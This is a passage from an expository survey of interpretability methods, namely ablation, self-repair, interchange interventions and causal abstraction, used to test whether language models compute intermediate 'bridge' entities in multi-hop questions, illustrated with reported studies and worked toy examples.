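In GPT-J, ablating early layers at the last few tokens did more harm than ablating the subject, and the harm grew with the number of hops. In Llama, the subject mattered much more. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers at the end of the question can retrieve the answer without first computing each bridge, and that weaker models rely on this more. They call this interpretation hypothesis-driven.

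In this experiment, noise on "Dallas" removes Dallas, Texas and Austin from everything computed afterwards. A large effect therefore shows only that the site carried subject-dependent information needed for the answer, which could have been any of the three. Liu and colleagues also justify their method by treating the answer's probability as a sum over paths, with one term for hop-by-hop reasoning and another for direct recall. If either path is enough by itself, as in an OR gate, removing one may lower the probability by less than that path's term in the sum.

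Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, isolated one bridge at a time. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". After training on two million four-hop questions, the model answered held-out ones perfectly. Linear probes could find all the bridges only at the last token before the answer, so the researchers ablated that position.

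The researchers paired each question with a second one that had a different entity at one hop and the same entities at the others. They copied the whole state at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and averaged P_clean − P_patched over 3,000 questions. Changing the first-hop entity did the most harm in layer 1 and little in higher layers. Changing the second-hop entity mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later hops mattered in still later layers. The answer therefore depended on each bridge only in a limited range of layers.

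One strength of the design is that both questions have the same final answer when the altered entity comes before the last hop, so the copied state cannot do harm by bringing in a different one. In a two-hop example, suppose the first question asks for the teacher of Jennifer's instructor, where the instructor is Robert and his teacher is Alice. The second asks for the advisor of Jennifer's mentor, where the mentor is William and his advisor is also Alice. Copying the state that represents William into the first run should make the model look up William's teacher, who may be Thomas, an answer to neither original question.

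Yao and colleagues scored only the loss of the old answer, Alice. This makes the edit a resampled ablation, which shows that what the site held was necessary for that answer. Counting how often Thomas appeared after the same edit would make it an interchange intervention, which tests whether the model computes with the new bridge.

The two studies need not conflict about whether models take the hops in order. Yao and colleagues tested combinations of invented facts that their model had never seen, so it could not have memorised the answers. Liu and colleagues used real facts about real entities, many of which will have appeared together in training text. Necessity is easier to demonstrate with invented facts because the model has fewer other ways to reach the answer when the bridge is removed.

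### When the answer survives

As with any OR gate, a second copy of the bridge or a good shortcut can keep the answer intact after an ablation. So can later components that behave differently once the bridge is missing, a response that researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it for an attention head as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE_head

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

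In 2023, McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the logit lost to ablation.

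A toy model from the same paper distinguishes the two responses. The output is y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input, x normally equals u, and f is a later component. With erasure, f = −x, so f always cancels x and the output is 0 whether or not x is present. With true self-repair, f is a backup that is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is removed, so the output is always u. Ablating x doesn't change the output in either case, but only in the self-repair case did x produce the output before ablation.

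Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for individual heads in several model families, on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and very uneven, and for some tokens the model did better without the head. The rescaling described above could restore around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat that figure as rough. They are fairly unworried about the consequences for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Components near the threshold are more likely to be misclassified.

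These findings are harder to apply to bridges, because the studies measured repair of what a component adds directly to the answer's logit. A representation of Texas may add almost nothing directly to the logit for "Austin", because it works through the later layers that look up the capital. If its direct effect is zero, the formula gives Δlogit itself, a negative number that measures the bridge's influence, not repair. McGrath and colleagues listed as an open question whether the Hydra effect also occurs for internal features.

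### Finding backups by removing two things

The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads, the name movers, normally copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing them along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

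As Mueller warned, ablating one head at a time tends to miss such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can be identical for a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head. Their method therefore ablates each candidate u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S, and scores how much its effect grows:

comp_u(S) = E(z_S − z_{S∪u}) − E(z_∅ − z_u)

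Each z is the model's list of logits after we remove the heads in its subscript, and ∅ means that we remove none. E is the average squared size of a change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability. A dormant backup head scores high, while a head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

They tested the method by ranking the other 141 heads and checking where the eight known backups came. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.60, and the best other method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Measuring heads only after removing the name movers scored about 0.77, and taking the difference between measurements with and without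 the name movers scored 0.94.

The selected heads also offset part of the effect of the ablation. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight candidates at their ordinary outputs, so that these heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across 12 further tests, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

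A researcher could use the same procedure to look for a shortcut by removing the bridge, then ablating each of the other sites to see which ones matter more than before. This mainly requires knowing what to remove first, and Gong and colleagues could rely on a circuit that others had already mapped. Their tests involved copying names and continuing repeated sequences, so we don't yet know how well the method works on recalled facts.

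### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that components switch on to repair damage. They argue that what looks like repair is an influence that was there all along. To test this, they changed the signal in the one or two most important directions gradually, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the model's true-or-false verdict. If a component switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. They found something closer to a straight line:

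E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here E_r is the contribution of direction r, λ is the dose, own_r is the part that does not depend on the dose, and γ_r is the slope. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, which means they contributed more as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, with R² from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the law, all with negative slopes.

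The difference affects how to interpret a small ablation effect. Suppose the bridge adds 1 to the score of "Austin", but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3. A counterweight may have been subtracting 0.7 and stopped when the bridge was removed. The bridge's net contribution was then 0.3 all along, and the model has no second route to the answer. Alternatively, a backup may have started adding 0.7, which means that the model has a second route and the ablation greatly understates the bridge's contribution. Ablating the responding component alone, with the bridge intact, would distinguish the two cases. The score would rise by 0.7 if the component is a counterweight and stay the same if it is a dormant backup.

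For the name movers, the truth seems to lie between the two accounts. Gong and colleagues measured the backups' direct contribution at +0.57 in the intact model and +1.68 after removing the name movers. So the backups were already active in the intact model, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but they were supporting the right answer. A negative slope can mean either that a component stops opposing the answer or that it supports the answer more strongly, and only the latter is extra support. Rescaling does not explain the result, because the AUC rose to 0.98 when Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed.

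The evidence for the straight-line law comes mostly from one task, judging statements true or false, measured at one token. Ahmad and colleagues claim it only for doses between −1 and +1, and acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. The law is still a good reason to try intermediate doses before describing a surviving answer as repair.

### When ablation breaks something else

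Ablation can also make an unused bridge look necessary. In a two-hop question, this most likely happens because the ablated site holds more than the bridge. For example, a model might go straight from Dallas to Austin but also represent Texas at the "Dallas" token without using it. Replacing the whole hidden state at that token also removes Dallas, so the model loses its shortcut and gets the answer wrong. A researcher who knows only that Texas was readable there could easily conclude that the model needed Texas.

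The other common cause is that the replacement puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. Rushing and Nanda point out that training did not prepare the model for such states. In the bracket-sequence networks, deleting two random directions lowered performance by about 20 points, so a 15-point drop from deleting a bridge direction would not be evidence that the bridge matters.

The basic safeguard is a size-matched random ablation. The researcher repeats the experiment on randomly chosen heads or directions, keeping the layer, the number removed and the type of replacement the same, and checks whether the bridge's effect is clearly larger. This takes many random draws, because a single draw can show a large effect by chance. When Gong and colleagues held eight random heads fixed instead of their selected eight, the logit difference fell by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37.

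Ablations that remove the same number of heads can do different amounts of damage. Gong and colleagues therefore searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal did and in how much it changed the output. When they removed these sets instead, their method's AUC for finding the backups fell from 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. So the original result depended on which heads they removed, not only on how much they disrupted the model.

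They also checked for side effects by measuring how far each ablation shifted the model's predictions on unrelated text, using KL divergence. The shift was 0.09 when they removed the name movers and the known backups, 0.14 with their own selection of heads in place of the backups, and 0.24 with random heads. It was 0.47 with heads chosen only for having large effects after the name movers were gone. Removing heads chosen this way can greatly reduce performance on the task because it damages the model generally.

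Random ablations elsewhere in the network cannot reveal that the bridge, Texas, shares its site with the city, Dallas. To check for this, the researcher can apply the same ablation to a question about Dallas that has nothing to do with Texas, such as which river runs through it. If the model can no longer answer that question either, the ablation has removed Dallas too. The researcher can also replace the hidden state at that site with one from the same question about Houston, which changes the city but keeps the bridge. If "Austin" still disappears, something other than Texas at that site was supporting the answer.

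## Interchange interventions: does the answer follow a replaced bridge?

An ablation can show only that the answer gets worse without the bridge. An interchange intervention replaces the bridge with another, and the two-hop hypothesis then predicts a specific answer. If the intervention changes the bridge in the Dallas question from Texas to California, the model should answer "Sacramento", which general damage to the network would rarely produce.

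### One interchange, step by step

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes an interchange intervention as fixing some variables of a causal model at the values they would have had on a different input. A researcher can do this to both the hypothesised two-hop algorithm and the network, then check whether they give the same answer.

1. Choose a base and a source. Here the base is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and the source is the same question about Oakland. The model should answer both correctly. If it doesn't know the capital of California, a failed interchange tells us nothing about whether it uses the bridge.
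2. Fix the site, for instance the whole vector at the city's name after layer 10. A researcher who tries many sites should choose one on some questions and report its score on others, because the best of many sites will look good partly by luck.
3. Run the source and save the activation at the site.
4. Run the base, overwrite the activation at the same site with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
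5. Compute the predicted answer. The two-hop algorithm takes the bridge from the source and the second hop from the base, so it predicts the capital of California, "Sacramento".
6. Score the result. Record whether the model gave the predicted answer and, separately, whether it stopped giving the old one.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy and its chance level

Repeating this over n pairs of questions gives two rates:

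IIA = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = R(bᵢ, B(sᵢ))]

Leaving rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

Here bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source of pair i, yᵢ is the model's ordinary answer to the base, and ŷᵢ is its answer after the interchange. B(sᵢ) is the source's bridge, and R applies the base's second hop to that bridge. The term 1[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues use interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) to measure how closely a network approximates a hypothesised algorithm.

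The leaving rate helps to interpret a middling IIA. Suppose that 90 of 100 interchanges change the answer, but only 55 produce the predicted one. The 35 that produce some third answer show that the site matters, which an ablation would also have shown, but not that later layers used the new bridge correctly. If instead only 55 interchanges change the answer, all to the predicted one, the other 45 leave the old answer in place. Those 45 are more likely to be explained by a competing route to the old answer than by damage.

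IIA also has a chance level, which depends on the pairs. Suppose a researcher asks which continent a city's country is on, using 100 pairs with different countries, and in 20 pairs both countries are on the same continent. In those 20 pairs the predicted answer is the same as the old answer, so a model whose answers don't depend on the bridge at all will still score 20%, with a leaving rate of zero. If another model scores 60% and gets all 20 of these pairs right, its answer followed the bridge in only 40 of the other 80. When a model gets every same-answer pair right, the corrected score is (IIA − p)/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with the same answer. Here it is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. It is simpler to leave out the same-answer pairs. Pairs with the same bridge, such as Dallas and Houston, test whether the answer stays the same and need a separate score.

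A small set of possible answers also makes the model more likely to give the predicted answer by chance. If an intervention scrambles the model's choice among six continents, the model will name the predicted one about one time in six. Inserting an activation from an unrelated text shows how often this happens.

### Swapping a concept in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested replaced bridges in three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They located the bridges with the Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to a vector affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over the current and all later positions. Combining this average with the model's readout matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction to a vector makes the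 model, on average, more likely to output "spider" at that point or later. The averaging is meant to find a direction that makes "spider" more likely across prompts, rather than one that reflects a vector's role in a single prompt.

To exchange two concepts, they computed

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where h is the model's vector, the columns of V are the lens directions for the two concepts, c holds the coordinates of h along them, and σ exchanges the two coordinates. If h has a coordinate of 6 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the new vector has 1 for "spider" and 6 for "ant". Everything outside the plane of the two directions stays the same. They made this exchange at every token position over a range of layers. No second question supplies the replacement, so this is not quite an interchange intervention, but the scoring is the same.

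One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They then ran 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each bridge with a random alternative of the same kind. The predicted answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku and 70% on both Sonnet and Opus. These rates are more informative than the swaps Lindsey and colleagues published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because those were selected successes. But the sample is small. If each prompt was tried once, a 95% confidence interval for 70% would run from about 56% to 81%, so the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be partly chance.

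Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same representation can feed different lookups. They asked several questions that named France, and swapped the lens direction for "France" with the one for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled its strength. These questions name the concept outright, so they test one hop.

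Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one of the answers. That follows only if the copies lie in different directions. The swap was applied at every token position, so it would have changed copies at different positions if they shared the "France" direction.

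### How much of the effect the lens directions carry

A swap along lens directions can succeed even if most of the model's representation of the bridge lies outside those directions. To find out how much each part contributes, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each bridge without using the lens. For example, they averaged the activations on prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all bridges. They split the result into the best approximation they could make from 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder.

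They repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What they swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions alone, as before | 60% |
| The lens component of the averaged representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the bridge's lens coordinates held at their ordinary values | 6% |

The small lens component was therefore as effective as the original swap, and the much larger remainder was less than half as effective. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect came through the lens directions. After the researchers swapped the remainder, later layers could compute the new bridge and write it into those directions. Holding the lens coordinates fixed prevented this and removed nearly all of the effect.

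For these prompts, this is good evidence that the bridge affects the answer mainly through the lens directions. It also shows that the size of a part can be a misleading measure of its influence, since a probe trained to explain as much variance as possible would mostly have found the part with little influence of its own.

### A concept the model uses in some tasks but not others

A successful interchange establishes use only for the question asked. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight short passages whose language was obvious from the text but never named. In each case they exchanged the passage's language for another over the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

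- When they asked for the language, the model answered "French" instead of "Spanish".
- When they asked for a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc.
- When they asked the model to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish.
- When they inserted a French sentence and asked whether the passage switched languages, the model still answered "Yes".

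Across the eight passages, the model's outputs followed the swap on essentially every trial when the task was to name the language or answer questions about it, but hardly changed in the other two tasks. The lens detected the language about equally often in all four tasks, so detecting it did not predict which tasks depended on the language representation.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that practised skills such as continuing a text bypass the lens directions. But the swap covered only the question, so the model could instead have continued the text by drawing directly on the passage's own tokens, which still carried Spanish. In either case, "Spanish" was readable at the question tokens during a task that did not depend on its being there.

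They also suppressed the lens directions as a group. At each token position in a band of layers, they removed the vector's components along its ten most active lens directions. They left the directions for the ten most likely next words intact, so that the ablation would disrupt reasoning more than the choice of the next word. In the strongest version of the ablation, Sonnet's accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to near zero. The model still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from passages about as well as before. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

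The ablation is not specific to the bridge. Besides "spider", the ten strongest directions may include those for "legs" and "number", which the model needs for the second lookup. Scores on open-ended trivia, summaries and translation also fell well below those of an unablated Haiku. So the ablation shows that two-hop answers depend on something in these directions, but only the swaps show that this includes the bridge.

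### A source that already contains the answer

An interchange can also succeed when the model never uses the bridge, usually because of answer leakage. As with denoising, the copied activation may already contain the source's answer. The extreme case is after the final layer, where the scores for the next word depend only on the vector at the last position. If a researcher replaces that whole vector with the one from the Oakland run, the model will always answer "Sacramento". The IIA is then 100%, even for a model that maps each city directly to its state capital and never represents the state.

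Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise this objection to one of their own experiments. They had Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, write out its reasoning about several candidate answers. At the token before the model named one candidate, they replaced the whole layer-20 vector with the vector from just before the model named another candidate in the same text. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Noise of the same size and a vector from another mention of the original candidate both had almost no effect.

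This success may be only weak evidence that the vector represents a choice between candidates. Han and colleagues call it "close to expected", because the full state just before a word must contain whatever later layers need to produce that word. The swap had almost no effect on the model's eventual conclusion, which changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any swap. Han and colleagues call this experiment exploratory and did not decide in advance how small a change would count as no effect, so it does not prove that the conclusion was independent of the swapped state.

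When a model answers a two-hop question immediately, the next word is the answer, so the objection applies fully to swapping the whole vector at the last token in a late layer. The objection is weaker when the swap is made at an earlier token, in an earlier layer or along only a few directions within the vector, though experimenters still need to test those swaps for leakage.

Layer timing can help test whether the "spider" direction changed the answer only because it contained some of "8". If so, swapping it should work at the same depth as swapping the answer directions. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps over different ranges of layers. On the trials where the swap had worked in Sonnet, swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent. The model therefore seems to have used the bridge before computing the answer, although a median does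 not rule out leakage of the answer into the bridge direction on individual prompts.

A second test changes the second hop of the source. Suppose the base still asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but the source asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. The model should answer "Sacramento" if the interchange transfers California, and "Los Angeles" if it transfers the source's finished answer. Using the same second hop in both questions prevents the source from bringing in a different request, but the predicted answer is then the same as the source's own, so a match can't distinguish the bridge from a leaked answer.

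The activation may carry the city as well as the bridge, so a memorised link from Oakland to "Sacramento" could still explain the answer even when the second hops differ. The lens swaps avoid this problem because they add only the direction for the new bridge. The averaged representations also help because their prompts used different clues and questions, which should dilute any single clue or answer.

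Researchers can also try to keep the answer out of the swapped directions. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied models that take both images and text, and replaced the representation of a country shown by its flag. When the question was about the capital, they excluded the names of capitals from the directions they could choose. This is only partial protection, because lens directions for different words can overlap, and because the replacement came from a run on the same question about another country's flag, in which the later layers will have computed that country's capital.

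### Swapping states in a model with latent thoughts

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, ran an interchange on a task with an exactly known bridge. Their three-layer transformer learned to replace written reasoning with six vectors, called latent thoughts, which it produces between an opening and a closing marker before it answers. Each question supplies three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the model has to compute

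s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. The bridge is s₂ and the answer is s₃. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, the bridge is 13 and the answer is 27. For 5, 2 and 2, the bridge is 11 and the answer is 23.

Liang and Pan paired questions that had the same x₃ but different bridges, like these two. They replaced the vector at one position in the base run with the vector from the source run, then counted how often the model stopped giving the base answer and how often it gave the source answer.

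| Position of the swap | Left the old answer | Reached the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| First thought | 97.5% | 80.1% |
| Second thought | 91.0% | 71.5% |

At the third thought, the swap still affected about half the examples. By the fifth, only 0.5% reached the new answer, and the swap had no effect at the sixth thought or the closing marker, although the bridge was readable at all six thoughts.

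The gap between the two rates grows from 8.6 percentage points at the opening marker to 19.5 at the second thought. In the cases that make up this gap, the model gave an answer that belonged to neither question, perhaps because it combined the new bridge with copies of the old one at other positions. Two questions with different bridges can have the same answer in this task (with x₃ = 10, bridges 1 and 6 both lead to 11), but such pairs can't have inflated the scores much. A working model would keep its answer on such a pair, and 98.7% of the swaps at the opening marker changed the answer.

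If we copy the state for bridge 11 into the first question, the model should answer 11 × 2 + 1 = 23. The source run gives the same answer, so leakage needs a separate check. In another experiment, Liang and Pan corrupted x₃, so that the model got the wrong answer, and then copied in latent thoughts from the uncorrupted run. This restored none of the right answers. If the thoughts had contained the finished answer in a usable form, copying them should have restored it.

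That result covers the six thoughts but not the opening marker, where the swap worked best. In a separate test that blocked attention, accuracy was only 4.9% when the answer position could attend to the opening marker but not to the thoughts or the closing marker. An answer stored at the opening marker would therefore have had to pass through the thoughts, which apparently did not carry it. Together, these experiments make it likely that the swap transferred the bridge.

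The conclusion is limited to one small model trained on short arithmetic problems. On questions with four or more hops, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable.

### When the answer does not follow a bridge the model uses

A model can use the bridge and still have a low IIA, for example when a shortcut favours the old answer. Suppose the bridge route adds 3 to the score of the capital of whichever state the bridge represents, and a memorised link from Dallas adds 2 to "Austin". After an interchange replaces Texas with California, "Sacramento" has 3 and "Austin" has 2, so the interchange succeeds. If the memorised link adds 4 instead, the model still answers "Austin" and the interchange fails, even though the bridge route still adds 3 to "Sacramento".

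Over many questions, IIA therefore measures how often the bridge route outweighs the alternatives, not how often that route operates. The difference between the two scores is more informative because it moves by 6 points towards "Sacramento" in both cases, from 5 to −1 with the weaker link and from 7 to 1 with the stronger one.

Strengthening the intervention can overcome a shortcut, which may partly explain why doubling the swap raised successes from 76 to 101 in the test with France and China. But a doubled swap no longer shows what the model does with a bridge of ordinary strength. It may also succeed in a model whose bridge normally contributes little.

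An intervention can also fail because it changes only part of the representation. Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and swapped the lens directions for "Canada" and "Australia", as Gurnee and colleagues had done with "spider" and "ant". The model answered "Australia" when asked for the country, but still answered "Ottawa" when asked for its capital. When they then replaced the component along up to 25 directions for each country, including those for related words such as "Canadian" and "maple", the model gave the capital as "Canberra".

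In their larger test, with flags of about 50 countries, swapping five directions chosen to reconstruct the model's own state redirected nearly every capital. Swapping about eight directions based on a list of names for the country redirected fewer than half. The second swap would have supported the false conclusion that the model does not look up the capital from the country it has recognised. Researchers can also learn a suitable set of directions by optimising interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) itself, but this risks activating dormant pathways.

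Copies at other positions can have the same effect. In the model with latent thoughts, swapping the fifth thought almost never produced the new answer, even though that thought held a usable copy of the bridge. Liang and Pan showed this by blocking the answer position from attending to the two markers and all but one of the thoughts. The model still got 47% of answers right with only the fifth thought available, and 97% with only the second. Swapping the fifth thought alone probably had no effect because the earlier thoughts still held the original bridge and the model relied on them more. To test a copy like this, a researcher would have to swap all the other copies and compare the results with and without the fifth swapped too.

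Finally, the model may use the information in a form that the intervention does not touch. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to continue passages whose lines were of roughly equal length. Sonnet broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage, and a swap that replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked Sonnet how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across eleven passages.

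Number words were also the hardest concepts to swap in the test with France and China. In general, swaps in that test failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the lens directions altogether or represents them in directions that do not match the number words.

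## Causal abstraction: does the whole computation match a two-hop algorithm?

An interchange intervention tests one variable of a hypothesised algorithm at one site. The third criterion, causal abstraction, requires the whole network to behave like the algorithm, so a researcher has to write out the full algorithm and match every variable to a part of the network.

### The two-hop algorithm as a causal model

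For the Dallas question, the algorithm has four variables: the subject S, the requested second relation r₂, the bridge B and the answer A. The question supplies S and r₂, and the algorithm computes the other two:

B = F_B(S)

A = F_A(B, r₂)

F_B looks up a city's state, and F_A looks up the requested fact about that state. S does not appear in the second equation, so in this algorithm the city affects the answer only through the state. A model with a shortcut from Dallas to Austin does not match the algorithm.

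Geiger and colleagues connect these variables to the network with an alignment, which has two parts. The first assigns each variable X its own group of activations, Π_X. The groups can't overlap, and some activations may belong to no group. The second is an alignment map for each variable, π_X, which translates the activations in its group into a value of X, for instance a vector at the bridge site into "Texas". The maps for the input and output are obvious, since the input tokens name the city and the highest-scoring next token is the answer. Researchers have to find the map for B by experiment.

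All the maps together form τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a complete setting of the algorithm. A companion map, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm H is a constructive causal abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

τ(L_i(x)) = H_ω(i)(τ(x))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input, make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run it. Both must produce the same setting of the algorithm's variables.

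This condition requires more than a successful swap. The translated settings include B as well as A, so the bridge site must hold Texas whenever the city is in Texas, whereas IIA compares only the answers. The condition also covers interventions on several variables at once. Suppose the base is the Dallas question, the bridge comes from the Oakland question, and the relation comes from "What is the largest city in the state containing Miami?" The algorithm then predicts "Los Angeles". The answers to the three questions are Austin, Sacramento and Jacksonville, so copying a finished answer from one of them could not produce this result.

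### A network that is always right and still fails

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small example that can be checked by hand. The task is logical AND: answer "true" only if both inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

o = h₁ + h₂ − 1

and answers "true" if o is above zero. Two true inputs give o = 0.05, and the other three inputs give −0.45, −0.5 and −1, so the network is right on every input.

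The hypothesised algorithm stores the first input in V₁ and the second in V₂, then combines them. The alignment pairs h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂. Each unit allows 16 interchanges, from four bases and four sources, which makes 32 in total. In six of them the algorithm predicts "true" and the network answers "false":

| Unit swapped | Base (x₁, x₂) | Source (x₁, x₂) | o after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
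| h₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | −0.05 |
| h₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| h₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 |
| h₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| h₂ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The other 26 succeed, for an IIA of 81.25%. The failures occur because each unit also gets 0.05 from the other unit's input. The network needs both of these contributions to clear the threshold reliably, and the swaps in the table remove at least one of them. Four of the six failures are exact ties, which count as "false".

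The score is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm predicts "false" in 24 of the 32 interchanges, so a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. Only eight interchanges should change the answer. The network correctly changes "true" to "false" in four of them but fails to change "false" to "true" in the other four.

Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for a single step on one of the failed interchanges. The new network passes all 32 interchanges and gives the same ordinary answers as before. Testing the two networks on questions alone therefore cannot show that only the new one matches the algorithm under this alignment.

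### Learning where the bridge is

A failed test may also mean that the researcher chose the wrong alignment. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a second AND network, whose hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

If we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source and swap h₁, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm gives "true". But if we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate is x₁ and its second is x₂. Swapping the first of these coordinates gives o = 0.08, which is "true". Every other interchange also succeeds, so the network matches the algorithm perfectly when we align the algorithm's variables with the rotated coordinates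 instead of individual neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. To find a bridge, it would work as follows:

1. Choose the algorithm, a site, and the number of dimensions, k, that the bridge may occupy there.
2. Prepare pairs of questions, each labelled with the answer that the algorithm predicts after the interchange, and start from a random rotation.
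3. For each pair, rotate the base and source vectors, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate the result back and let the later layers run.
4. Measure how far the network's output is from the predicted answer, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Freeze the rotation and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

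If the columns of P are the k directions that the search has found, the swap is

h_new = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Step 5 matters because the search can adjust many numbers, while there are only 50 U.S. states. A vector in Gemma-3-4B-it has 2,560 numbers, so even a search for a single direction has 2,559 numbers to adjust. The held-out pairs should therefore include states that were not used in the search. The 2023 paper's tables report IIA on the training pairs.

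Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to output true when two pairs of objects are both equal, as in (A, A, B, B), or both unequal, as in (A, B, C, D). DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for an algorithm that first decides whether each pair is equal, while alignments with groups of whole neurons reached at most 73% at the same layer. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance.

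A second experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead. The model BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for the variable "the first word entails the second". Geiger and colleagues then searched within that subspace for smaller parts that encode the identity of the individual words, and swapping those parts succeeded up to 98% of the time. The network had apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network stayed at chance, so the equality network had computed the relation.

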